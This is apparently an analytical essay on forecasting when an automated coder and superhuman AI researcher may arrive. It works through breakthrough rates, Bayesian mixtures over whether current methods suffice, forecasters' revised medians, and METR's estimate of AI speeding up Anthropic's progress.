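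Davidson's formula leads to the same conclusion. Setting *m* to 1 turns *k*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1) into *k*/(*k* + *n*), which is Lindy's law. The median wait a forecaster would have expected at the outset, *m* − 1, is then zero. Lindy's law therefore relies only on how long the wait has been and ignores general knowledge that large advances take time. For an advance as large as the transformer, a 25% chance in three years looks more like the top of a reasonable range than the middle.

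Lindy's law also gives a probability that the trend forecasters extend will end. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019 and gets a 22% chance that its trend ends within two years, since 2/(2 + 7) is 0.22. Over three years the chance is 30%, slightly higher than the chance of a new paradigm. Anyone who uses the law to argue for an early breakthrough should accept this figure too, although a trend can also end by getting steeper.

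### Why the rate may rise or fall

All three methods take their rate from the past, when AI research had fewer people and much less computing power. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that fields usually add enough researchers to make up for the easy ideas running out, so the time between advances stays about the same. AI research has grown faster than other fields, so he expects the next paradigm to arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

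How much sooner a breakthrough should come depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every three years. If research effort was 1 unit in the first three years after the transformer, it was 2 in the next three and 4 in the three after that, for a total of 7. The coming three years would add 8. Applying Lindy's law to effort instead of time gives a three-year chance of 8/(8 + 7), or 53%. But if each 1% increase in total effort is equally likely to produce a breakthrough, as Davidson assumes, steady growth makes a breakthrough equally likely every year, and the three-year chance goes back to about 25%. The field's growth raises the rate of breakthroughs only if the field is growing faster than it used to, or if ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than Davidson supposes.

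Cheaper computing helps because researchers can test more unusual ideas at a realistic scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which cost around $4.6 million in 2020, according to the Open Philanthropy report. The report's estimate of the computation a human brain performs over 30 years is only about three times as large.

In an online argument about new paradigms, one commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Another replied that a training run of GPT-3's size, which uses roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, now cost about $200,000 and would cost perhaps $30,000 in five years. If AGI needs only about that much computation, many groups can soon afford to look for it. The first commenter asked why a lifetime was the right comparison, when evolution had needed vastly more computation to produce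 the brain. Davidson's estimates of the computation in a lifetime and in evolution differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

The more optimistic commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at only around 20% if the current wave of progress fizzled out. That is a rate of 2.2% a year, a fifth of what Lindy's law gives for a paradigm as large as the transformer. The disagreement is smaller than these rates suggest, because AGI requires the new paradigm to arrive and then to work well enough. Two people can quote very different rates and still mostly agree if one is forecasting the discovery and the other is forecasting the AGI that might result.

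AI could raise the rate further by doing the research itself. If breakthroughs come in proportion to algorithmic progress, the forecaster can multiply the rate by the research progress multiplier. With a base rate of 5% a year and illustrative multipliers of 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, the yearly rates add up to 0.05 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 0.7, which gives a three-year chance of 50%, compared with 14% without the multipliers. But AI that speeds up research this much would also bring the automated coder sooner on the existing trend, leaving less time for a breakthrough to matter. Assuming proportionality may also overstate the effect, since recent tests have found AI much better at engineering than at inventing new methods.

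The chance of a breakthrough in a given year also depends on what AI companies choose to work on. Alexander argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving, but that if progress stopped, they would try the many proposals they already have and find one that worked after a few months of confusion. The rate of breakthroughs would then be low while the trend holds and high once it breaks. It is plausible that companies will wait while the trend holds, but much less certain that they would find a replacement so quickly. In an example from his other essay, aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. AI companies have far stronger reasons to keep going, but that doesn't guarantee that any of their existing proposals will work.

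### From a discovery to faster coding

A breakthrough affects the forecast only if it helps with coding. If breakthroughs arrive at a rate *h* and each has a chance *q* of helping with coding, useful ones arrive at a rate *qh*. With *h* at 5% a year and *q* at one half, the useful rate is 2.5% a year, so the chance of at least one useful breakthrough is 7% within three years and 22% within ten. Halving the 39% chance of any breakthrough within ten years would give a slightly low estimate, because a second breakthrough might help with coding even if the first doesn't.

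Companies then need time to scale up the method and build it into their models. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercial success based on it. If the next paradigm took as long, the 25% point in Alexander's calculation would move from 2029 to 2034. Alexander expects a much shorter delay because most of those five years went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A company willing to bet on a new method could train a very large model with it almost immediately.

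That is probably right about the hardware, but other delays remain. OpenAI already had large data centres when it got its first convincing results on reasoning models, yet it took more than a year to release one. A method such as feeding vectors back during pre-training would also use existing chips inefficiently. But an AI company can use a new model for its own programming before releasing it, and that internal use is what matters for an automated coder. A delay of one to two years seems a fair central guess for a method that fits existing hardware.

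If the delay is *d* years and no useful discovery has already been made but not yet taken effect, the chance that one has taken effect by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*qh*(*t* − *d*)) from year *d* onward. A delay of 18 months lowers the chance for the next three years from 7% to less than 4%. Together, the adjustments for relevance and delay reduce the original 14% by almost three-quarters.

Outsiders, however, can't be sure that no breakthrough is already on its way. Few people in 2018 knew how important the transformer would become, and a company may keep a discovery secret until it releases a product. If useful discoveries have been arriving at the same rate all along, those from the past 18 months will take effect during the next 18, and the three-year chance is still 7%. The delay lowers the near-term probability only for someone who has good reason to think that no recent discovery is waiting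 to take effect.

The forecaster must take the same care about dates with Lindy's law. The transformer is nine years old if its age is counted from its discovery in 2017, and the forecaster must then add a delay to the predicted date of the next advance. Counting from ChatGPT in 2022 makes it four years old and gives a 3/7, or 43%, chance of another such moment within three years, with no delay to add. The two versions differ so much because a single past case is very little evidence.

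### A worked example

The remaining step is to combine the breakthrough with a forecast from existing trends. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

1. **Trend alone.** The chance of an automated coder is 25% by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2030. It then rises to 58%, 64%, 69%, 73%, 76% and 79% at the ends of the next six years.
2. **Rate.** From the start of 2027, breakthroughs larger than those already in the trend arrive at 10% a year. Half of them matter for coding, so the useful rate is 5%.
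3. **Delay.** A breakthrough takes effect at the end of the year after its discovery, or about 18 months later on average. None is on its way at the start.
4. **Effect.** Once the first useful breakthrough takes effect, progress towards the automated coder is twice as fast. Later ones add nothing.

To find the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030, take each possible date for the breakthrough in turn. There is a 4.9% chance of a useful discovery in 2027, which takes effect at the end of 2028. The two years after that then count as four, so AI gets as far by the end of 2030 as it would otherwise have got by the end of 2032, when the chance is 64%. There is a 4.6% chance that the first useful discovery comes in 2028 and takes effect at the end of 2029. One year then counts as two, and the chance is the 58% from the end of 2031. In the remaining 90.5% of cases, nothing has changed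 by the end of 2030 and the chance is 50%. The total is

0.049 × 64% + 0.046 × 58% + 0.905 × 50% ≈ 51%

The table repeats the calculation for other years and for a useful rate of 20%. That is close to the rate we would get if we counted every advance since 2010 and assumed they all mattered for coding.

| By the end of | Trend alone | Breakthrough in effect, at 5% a year | Automated coder, at 5% a year | Automated coder, at 20% a year |
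|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 2029 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 42% |
| 2030 | 50% | 14% | 51% | 54% |
| 2031 | 58% | 18% | 60% | 63% |
| 2032 | 64% | 22% | 66% | 70% |

A 5% chance of a breakthrough each year moves the median only about five weeks earlier, and a 20% chance moves it nearly four months earlier. The effect is small because a breakthrough has to occur and then spend a year or two in development, and it helps only if the automated coder is still unfinished by then. Even if a useful breakthrough completed the automated coder on the day it took effect, a 5% annual chance would move the median only about seven months earlier.

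The example also treats the trend and the breakthrough as independent, though both depend on how fast research goes. If research is faster than expected, breakthroughs come sooner, but the trend also reaches an automated coder sooner without them. If research is slower, a breakthrough has more time to happen before the trend gets there, but less research is done each year to produce one. A simulation can account for this by drawing the speed of research once in each run and using it for both.

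The breakthrough rate matters far more if the trend stops short of the milestone and only a breakthrough can restart it. Suppose a useful breakthrough would then complete the automated coder as soon as it took effect. At a rate of 5% a year, the median wait would be 14 years for the discovery plus 18 months for it to take effect, so the automated coder would arrive in 2042. At 20% a year, the total wait would be about five years, so it would arrive at the end of 2031.

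## Whether superhuman coding requires a breakthrough

In the last worked example, a breakthrough hardly changed the date if existing methods could produce an automated coder without it, but largely determined the date if they could not. In the first case, a breakthrough would only make the automated coder arrive sooner. In the second, nobody will have an automated coder until a breakthrough happens. A forecaster who is unsure which case is right has to give some weight to both.

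### Giving each view its weight

Let *p* be the probability that current methods are enough. "Current methods" here means language models improved by advances of the size that the trends already contain, such as the training of reasoning models. *T*(*t*) is the chance of an automated coder by date *t* if current methods are enough, and *B*(*t*) is the chance if they are not. The overall chance is a mixture of the two:

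*F*(*t*) = *p* × *T*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *B*(*t*)

Suppose *p* is 0.7, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is 60% on the first view and 15% on the second. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%.

A breakthrough that would only speed up progress belongs in *T*. *B* has to include both the time until a discovery and the time companies need to build it into their models.

Most published arguments that current methods will fall short are about artificial general intelligence. A forecaster can accept such an argument and still give coding a high *p*, because an automated coder doesn't have to choose research directions or found new sciences. The argument applies to coding only if programmers need the ability that current AI is said to lack.

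### Knowledge that has to be in the weights

The most detailed argument is Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the first general AI to learn much as the brain does. His argument has four steps.

1. People gain new knowledge through lasting changes in their brains over months and years. Better notes are no substitute.
2. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it has to get anything new from the text in front of it.
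3. Some knowledge is too layered for that. Each concept depends on earlier ones, and the model has only a limited number of layers in which to work through them before each token.
4. Training a model to imitate people doesn't solve the problem. The model can copy what a person does after a month of study, but not the process by which years of study change that person.

To illustrate the third step, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and the model starts with the same weights at every token. A student would also be lost at first, but would start to understand the books after a few weeks of study.

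One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that its first few layers can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that these explanations only make the textbook longer. Nobody has run the experiment, so the third step is still a conjecture.

The argument applies to coding only with a fifth step, that programming at an AI company requires this kind of learning. Byrnes denies that METR's eight-hour tasks require it. He imagines a person who has read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night. He thinks that person could do the tasks by recombining familiar pieces, without learning anything new. But he thinks models fail more often in unusual private codebases, where many parts depend on one another in ways that appear nowhere on the internet.

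An AI company's codebase fits that description, so the argument has some force for coding. But the company can train each new model on the company's code, and its researchers can supply the new concepts. Byrnes's most ambitious test excludes both kinds of help. He imagines sealing a data centre full of AI "geniuses" for the equivalent of 100 years and asks whether they would develop entirely new fields of science. An AI could fail that test and still replace every programmer at Anthropic. The commenter made a similar point about AI research in general, which can draw on well-developed ideas from statistics, machine learning and performance engineering.

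### Ideas that nobody has supplied

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. He says a computer won't contain them by accident, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. He concludes that forecasters should spread their probability over a long period.

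The argument relies on a distinction between originating an idea and copying it. A child forms the concept of a chair largely alone and later learns the word for it, whereas a language model gets the concept from human writing. Someone can originate an idea even if others had it first. Tsvi gives less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current line of work will produce general intelligence by 2030. Demski put the chance of general intelligence by then at about 60%.

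Demski replied that models already have a little of this creativity, and that automating AI research doesn't mainly depend on it. Companies are concentrating on programming and on getting AI to act independently. If AI does the laborious work, human researchers have more time for ideas. Tsvi doubted that this would help much, because someone with ten times as much free time doesn't have ten times as many deep ideas, and doing research three times as fast achieves nothing if it's headed in the wrong direction.

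That exchange is about what happens after AI takes over coding, so it gives no reason to think that AI can't take it over. Another of Tsvi's points favours an early date for coding. He argues that when a model does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Programming may be such a task, in which case a company could automate it without being close to general intelligence.

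*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* asks separately whether language models can become generally intelligent and, if they can't, whether they can still automate their own research. Its author expects the answer to both to be no. In this scenario, AI companies would arrange huge numbers of agents into an imitation of a research industry, which would get stuck well before takeoff. This prediction is more relevant to the forecast than an argument about general intelligence, but research could also get stuck because the agents write excellent code for bad experiments.

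### Learning a job by doing it

Patel (2025) raises a more practical objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He notes that AI companies pay for special training in web browsing, spreadsheets and other office skills, which would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. If they aren't, he argues, general intelligence isn't close.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so it would be impractical to build a training programme for each. He argues that people are valuable because they don't need a separate training programme for every task.

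This argument is strong for office work in general but weaker for an AI company's own programming. The company has to train its AI for only one workplace, and thousands of copies can share the result. In an earlier essay, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel treated software engineering as a partial exception. So much of the work in software is already text, but he expected written summaries to be a brittle way of preserving experience in other fields. The office training also isn't much evidence about coding, since the companies also want to sell AI to people who use spreadsheets.

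Patel also finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for general intelligence, which people have sought for most of a century. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years. Greenblatt, commenting on the earlier essay, expected AI to automate all of AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best humans. They disagree about whether AI can automate research before it reaches human-level learning, but an automated coder could come before such learning on either view.

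Others doubt that the obstacle requires a new learning method. The newsletter Interconnects calls it a problem of building better systems around the model. It expected these systems to handle a user's information better in 2026 and to produce something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The shortage should be less severe for coding, because programmers already leave detailed records of their changes.

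### New methods that build on language models

Greenblatt argued in a 2025 reply to Byrnes that even if current methods fall short, a breakthrough need not mean starting again. Researchers will have a weaker version of a new method before they have a complete one, and they can combine the weaker version with language models. The benefits would then arrive gradually and might look like a continuation of the old trend. Greenblatt gave only about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress occurring before AI can do all AI research.

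Byrnes expects something much more abrupt. He thinks a brain-like method would attract little attention until it could do things that language models can't, and by then it would be nearly complete. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research. He also doubts that researchers could usefully attach parts of the new method to a language model.

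Another commenter objected that evolution built the brain in small steps, so each part must have been useful when it appeared. Someone else answered that this doesn't help people who copy the finished design. If they copy a modern steam engine one piece at a time, they may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

The steam engine example is a fair reply to the point about copying the brain, but AI companies mostly keep whatever improves their existing models. Reasoning models came about this way, and crude forms of online learning could too. Greenblatt's gradual path seems more likely than Byrnes's abrupt one for coding, where a company can measure small improvements quickly.

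The choice changes the shape of *B*. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a new paradigm would continue from where language models stopped, at the same rate. If the interruption lasted two years, *B* would be the trend distribution shifted two years later. For example, if *T* is 25% at the end of 2027, *B* is 25% at the end of 2029, and the total in the opening example rises from 46.5% to 49.5%.

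An interruption may last longer than two years. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has spent decades promoting designs loosely based on the brain. He now proposes a model that predicts a compressed description of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next word. If such ideas take another decade to work, *B* stays low until the late 2030s. In Byrnes's view, *B* then rises steeply, and superhuman coding arrives at almost the same time as superintelligence.

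### What the results of 2026 change

Much of the evidence in these arguments comes from models that are now old. In the debate with Tsvi, Demski agreed that models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when a question departed from the textbook. The models' proofs of new theorems usually assumed what they were supposed to prove.

*Hurtling through 2026* reports that by the summer of that year, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several AI systems also got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where every model had failed the hardest problem a year earlier.

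These proofs are strong evidence that models can succeed on problems unlike those in their training data, but weaker evidence that they can invent concepts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who admitted in February that he had underrated existing models. Litt still asked whether a language model could invent something like a scheme, the foundational concept of modern algebraic geometry. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Byrnes points out that people did mathematics for a long time without software to verify each step.

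Large software projects provide more direct evidence about coding. Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Agents had already done useful work on such projects that would have taken humans months, which we would not expect if fixed weights made long projects impossible.

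Byrnes could answer, as he did about the eight-hour tasks, that these projects need no real learning. His theory could then still be right, but it would lose its relevance to the forecast, because if a year of programming requires no learning in his sense, an automated coder may not require much either.

The projects leave room for doubt, because Redwood Research expected the time horizon at 90% reliability to be only hours or days, and because AI remains much worse at work that is hard to check.

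| Premise | After the results of 2026 | Does an automated coder depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't solve problems unlike those in their training data | Much weaker | Partly |
| A model must change its weights to complete a long project | Weaker, at least where a program can check the work | Yes |
| Models can't pick up a company's unwritten knowledge | Largely untouched | Yes |
| Models can't invent important new concepts | Largely untouched | Very little |

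The remaining argument that coding requires a breakthrough therefore depends mainly on the third premise, so it is reasonable to put *p* well above one half for an automated coder, and lower for an AI that could replace the whole research staff.

### What Greenblatt's 65% measures

Using Greenblatt's published estimate as *p* would be a mistake for several reasons, even though the two look similar. In his 2025 exchange with Byrnes, he gave about a 65% chance that language models scale all the way to full automation of AI research and are the key paradigm, conditional on general AI arriving before 2035.

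Conditioning on early arrival raises the probability that language models are enough, because early arrival is more likely if they are. Suppose AI that can do all AI research has an 80% chance of arriving before 2035 if language models are enough and a 40% chance if they aren't. If *p*, the unconditional probability that they are enough, is 0.48, the chance of arrival before 2035 is 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384 with language models plus 0.52 × 0.4 = 0.208 without them, or 0.592 in total. Given arrival before 2035, the probability that language models are enough is then 0.384/0.592, or 65%. So a person could agree with Greenblatt's figure and still think it slightly more likely than not that language models will fall short. If the condition were arrival by the end of 2029, with chances of 60% and 15%, the same calculation would give 79%.

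Other differences raise *p*. Greenblatt's figure is about which method succeeds first. If a new method succeeded in 2031 and language models would have succeeded in 2033, the case would count toward *p* but not toward the 65%. If this happened in a tenth of the cases where language models were enough and AI arrived before 2035, *p* in the example would be 0.57 instead of 0.48. Automating all of AI research is also harder than automating the coding, and Greenblatt gave the figure before the results of 2026.

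He didn't consider his estimate stable either. He could imagine changing it after more thought, though not to above 90% or below 30%. Others already gave figures outside that range. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), put the chance that language models would scale to a transformative technology at about 20%, though that isn't an estimate of *p* for coding either.

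### What a delay would show

If no automated coder has arrived by some date, the forecaster should lower *p*, because a delay is more likely when current methods are not enough. By Bayes' rule, the new value is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *T*) / [*p*(1 − *T*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *B*)]

In the opening example, the chance that current methods are enough but have not succeeded by the end of 2029 is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28. The chance that they are not enough and no breakthrough has delivered an automated coder by then is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. These sum to 0.535, so the new *p* is 0.28/0.535, or about 0.52.

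The next table adds illustrative values for other years.

| By the end of | *T* | *B* | Overall chance | *p* if nothing has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 3% | 18% | 0.64 |
| 2028 | 45% | 8% | 34% | 0.58 |
| 2029 | 60% | 15% | 46.5% | 0.52 |
| 2030 | 70% | 21% | 55% | 0.47 |
| 2032 | 82% | 32% | 67% | 0.38 |
| 2035 | 90% | 45% | 76.5% | 0.30 |

The mixture's median is around May 2030, about 13 months later than the median of the trend distribution alone. The effect on the tail is larger, as the chance that there is still no automated coder by the end of 2035 rises from 10% to 23.5%. Starting with *p* at 0.5 would move the median almost another year and a half later, to the autumn of 2031.

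Forgetting to update *p* makes later forecasts too optimistic. Suppose the end of 2029 has passed without an automated coder. The chance of one in the next three years is 38% with *p* updated to 0.52, but it would be 45% if *p* were left at 0.7.

The size of the update depends on how confident the trend forecast was. If *T* had been 90% by the end of 2029, a delay would cut *p* from 0.7 to 0.22. Demski accepted in the debate with Tsvi that the more strongly he expects success before 2030, the more not seeing it by then should count against deep learning. He also expects growth in computing power to slow by about 2030, which would make success in any later year less likely even if the methods are sound.

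A delay can also have causes unrelated to the methods. If investors cut their spending in 2027, the forecaster should lower *T* to allow for the smaller computers before updating *p*. With *T* at 40% for the end of 2029, *p* falls only to 0.62.

The trend at that point would be more informative than the delay alone. Suppose engineers' coding uplift had stayed at 5x for two years while computing power kept growing, and that this plateau is four times as likely if current methods are not enough. *p* would then fall from 0.52 to 0.22. If uplift had instead reached 15x and was still climbing, and this is twice as likely if current methods are enough, *p* would go back up to 0.69.

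## From model outputs to an overall forecast

The AI Futures Model extends trends in current methods, so forecasters have to adjust its output by hand to account for the chance that those methods fall short, and for anything else the model leaves out or may have got wrong. The AI Futures Project therefore publishes two distributions for each forecaster: the model's output with that person's parameter values, and an overall forecast that states what the person believes.

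According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model's output isn't enough on its own because data support only some of the parameter values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considers the model the best existing one of AI automating its own research. He doesn't trust its dates much, but he trusts no other single method more.

### Adjustments the forecasters have made

In April 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His overall median was 2030, because he suspected the model had faults he hadn't found. In December 2025 he wrote that 2030 now looked more right.

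It was still too early to know when a superhuman coder would arrive, so Lifland was judging the old forecast by a newer one. He still had a point, because the interpolation bug and the missing diminishing returns were the kind of unknown error he had allowed for.

Lifland also adjusted the new model's forecast, moving the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made a smaller allowance for unknown errors than he had for the earlier model, because the team had tested this one better. He also added an allowance for data, since the model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. If companies can't rely fully on AI-generated data, he expects somewhat slower progress.

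Kokotajlo's December median was 2030, one year later than the model's 2029, and he widened the distribution in both directions. Intuitively, he thought automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. By August 2026 he was accepting its output almost unchanged. He moved the date one month earlier and became slightly more confident, partly because his three anchors agreed.

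Halstead joined the forecast in August and found the model too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, then reweighted the simulated runs to match. In rounded figures, 70% of the runs reach the milestone before 2030, 20% between 2030 and 2035, and 10% later. Changing these shares to 60%, 20% and 20% means counting each early run 0.86 times and each late run twice. Early runs tend to have faster takeoffs, so the reweighting also changes the forecast for later milestones.

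The same adjustment is easier to criticize when its assumptions are written as probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is badly misleading, and that in this case the chance of an automated coder is 20% by January 2030 and 40% by January 2035, instead of the model's 70% and 90%. The overall chances are then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% by 2030 and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% by 2035. A critic can ask whether a 20% chance of the model being misleading is too high, or why a misleading model should always mean a later date.

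Adjusting a model's output can also shorten a timeline, as takeoff forecasts show. In December, Lifland raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because he knew the model left out AI's help with designing and making chips, which would speed up takeoff.

### Why allowances for the unknown usually mean later dates

Unknown obstacles are likely to matter more than unknown breakthroughs. AI has to overcome every obstacle to a job before it can do the job, so overlooking even one makes a forecast too early. A breakthrough brings the date forward only if it is bigger than the advances already included in the trend and takes effect in time.

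Uncertainty about a model also extends the late end of a forecast more than the early end, but this is a weaker reason for a later median than it seems. If a model's median is 24 months away, it can be at most 24 months too late, but it can be too early by any amount. Suppose the model's forecast is lognormal with an 80% interval of 12 to 48 months, and the forecaster adds an equal amount of independent uncertainty about the model. The interval widens to between 9 and 64 months. The average wait rises from 28 months to 32, but the median stays at 24, and the chance of arrival within a year rises from 10% to 18%.

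The possibility that a model may be wrong is a reason to widen its distribution, but moving the median also requires a reason to think that the errors mostly run in one direction. The April 2025 model gave some support for that, since most of the corrections to it led to later dates. But if the estimate in METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is right, that model's successor predicted progress that was too slow. Errors in opposite directions give little reason to assume that the next model will predict progress that is too fast.

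Another reason Kokotajlo gave in December was that he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates. A late date protects a forecaster from looking alarmist, but a government preparing for automated AI research would think it more cautious to plan for an early one. The consequences of being wrong should affect how people act on a probability without changing the probability.

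The probability of unforeseen breakthroughs belongs mainly in the early part of the distribution. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough. A forecaster who lowers the early probability because the trend alone would take longer also removes the probability that came from breakthroughs.

### Making both allowances

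A forecaster can treat obstacles and breakthroughs as separate possibilities, each with its own probability and effect, instead of assuming that they cancel out. For example, a forecaster starting from the beginning of 2027 might assign a 20% chance to a hidden obstacle that adds two years and a 20% chance to a breakthrough that saves two years, and assume that the two never happen together.

| By the end of | Model alone | Obstacle only | Breakthrough only | Both allowances |
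|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 20% | 32% | 27% |
| 2028 | 45% | 36% | 50% | 41% |
| 2029 | 60% | 53% | 63% | 56% |
| 2030 | 70% | 65% | 72% | 67% |

The final figure for 2029 is a weighted average of the model's chances by the end of 2029 (60%), 2027 (25%) and 2031 (77%), which is 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.2 × 77%, or 56%. Although the allowances are equal and opposite, together they raise the chance for 2027 and lower it for the later years.

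The 2027 figure leaves out the delay between a discovery and its use. If no breakthrough can take effect before 2028, the chance for 2027 is 20% instead of 27%. So obstacles should outweigh breakthroughs for near dates, but the forecaster should reach that result by accounting for the delay rather than by adding a year out of habit.

Double counting is harder to avoid, because the same evidence can enter a forecast in several places. For example, the uplift trend already reflects AI's weak judgement and limited trustworthiness, so these would justify a further delay only if they hold back uplift more over time, as Halstead suggested. Kokotajlo's one-month shift came from comparing events with *AI 2027*. That comparison and his model both use estimates of AI's speed-up, so some evidence may be counted twice, but a one-month shift is too small for this to matter.

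Other overlaps could be larger. A forecaster who has already assigned a 30% probability to current methods not being enough shouldn't add another delay for "something missing" without saying what else it covers. The allowance for data bottlenecks would partly repeat the benchmarks-and-gaps method's allowance for unknown gaps. It helps to write down what each allowance is for and to remove it once the model includes that factor.

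### The record of revised medians

The table gives the overall medians in order of publication.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | | |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 | New model with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
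| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New anchors for uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's first figure, from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, refers to the intelligence explosion, so it isn't directly comparable with his later dates for coding.

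Lifland's first two dates also look closer together than they are. In the December model, a superhuman coder arrives about a year after an automated coder. His December forecast therefore implies a superhuman coder around mid-2033, roughly three years later than he forecast in April.

The April 2026 change in the forecasts came mostly from data. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The April post lists the December medians as late 2029 and early 2032, slightly earlier than the dates in the December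 post.

In August, Lifland and colleagues said their dates were only slightly earlier and they were somewhat more confident, because they had better models and more evidence.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was 2031. In August 2026, it was about the end of 2028. Three months later, he expected one in 2027.

### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

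METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. The increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, which is the AI Futures Project's figure. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. With the same 80% share, the speedup from AI alone would be between 1.24x and 2.6x.

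Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the August model, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later. Simple extrapolations give July or September 2027 when based on research taste, and mid-2028 when based on employees' self-reported productivity.

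Filtering the runs finds the parameter values that best fit the surprise, but it keeps the model's equations, which may be what failed. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 20% chance that the equations were badly wrong, and had put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up at 20% if they were wrong and 4% if they were right. After the speed-up is observed, the probability that the equations are wrong rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.032), or 56%. A surprise this large should therefore increase the allowance for model error, even as it moves the forecast date earlier. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

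The observation may be wrong instead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that a published curve supports the 1.9x, but that outsiders can check much less of the case for AI's 80% share because Anthropic removed most of the relevant evidence from the public report. METR's own recalculations, using other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x.

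Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes faster growth in computing power for experiments as a rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but did not rule this out. In one of Greenblatt's models, if computing power for experiments were twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in what AI contributes. Anthropic would also have good reason to spend more on experiments if AI was making its researchers more productive.

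Tadepalli also cites a survey at OpenAI, in which the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast as with GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, so the survey understates the gain over working without AI, and it covers a different company. The point about experiments is stronger. Given that point, AI is still a substantial cause of the acceleration, but 1.7x looks more like the upper half of the plausible range than the middle.

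### What the reversals show about calibration

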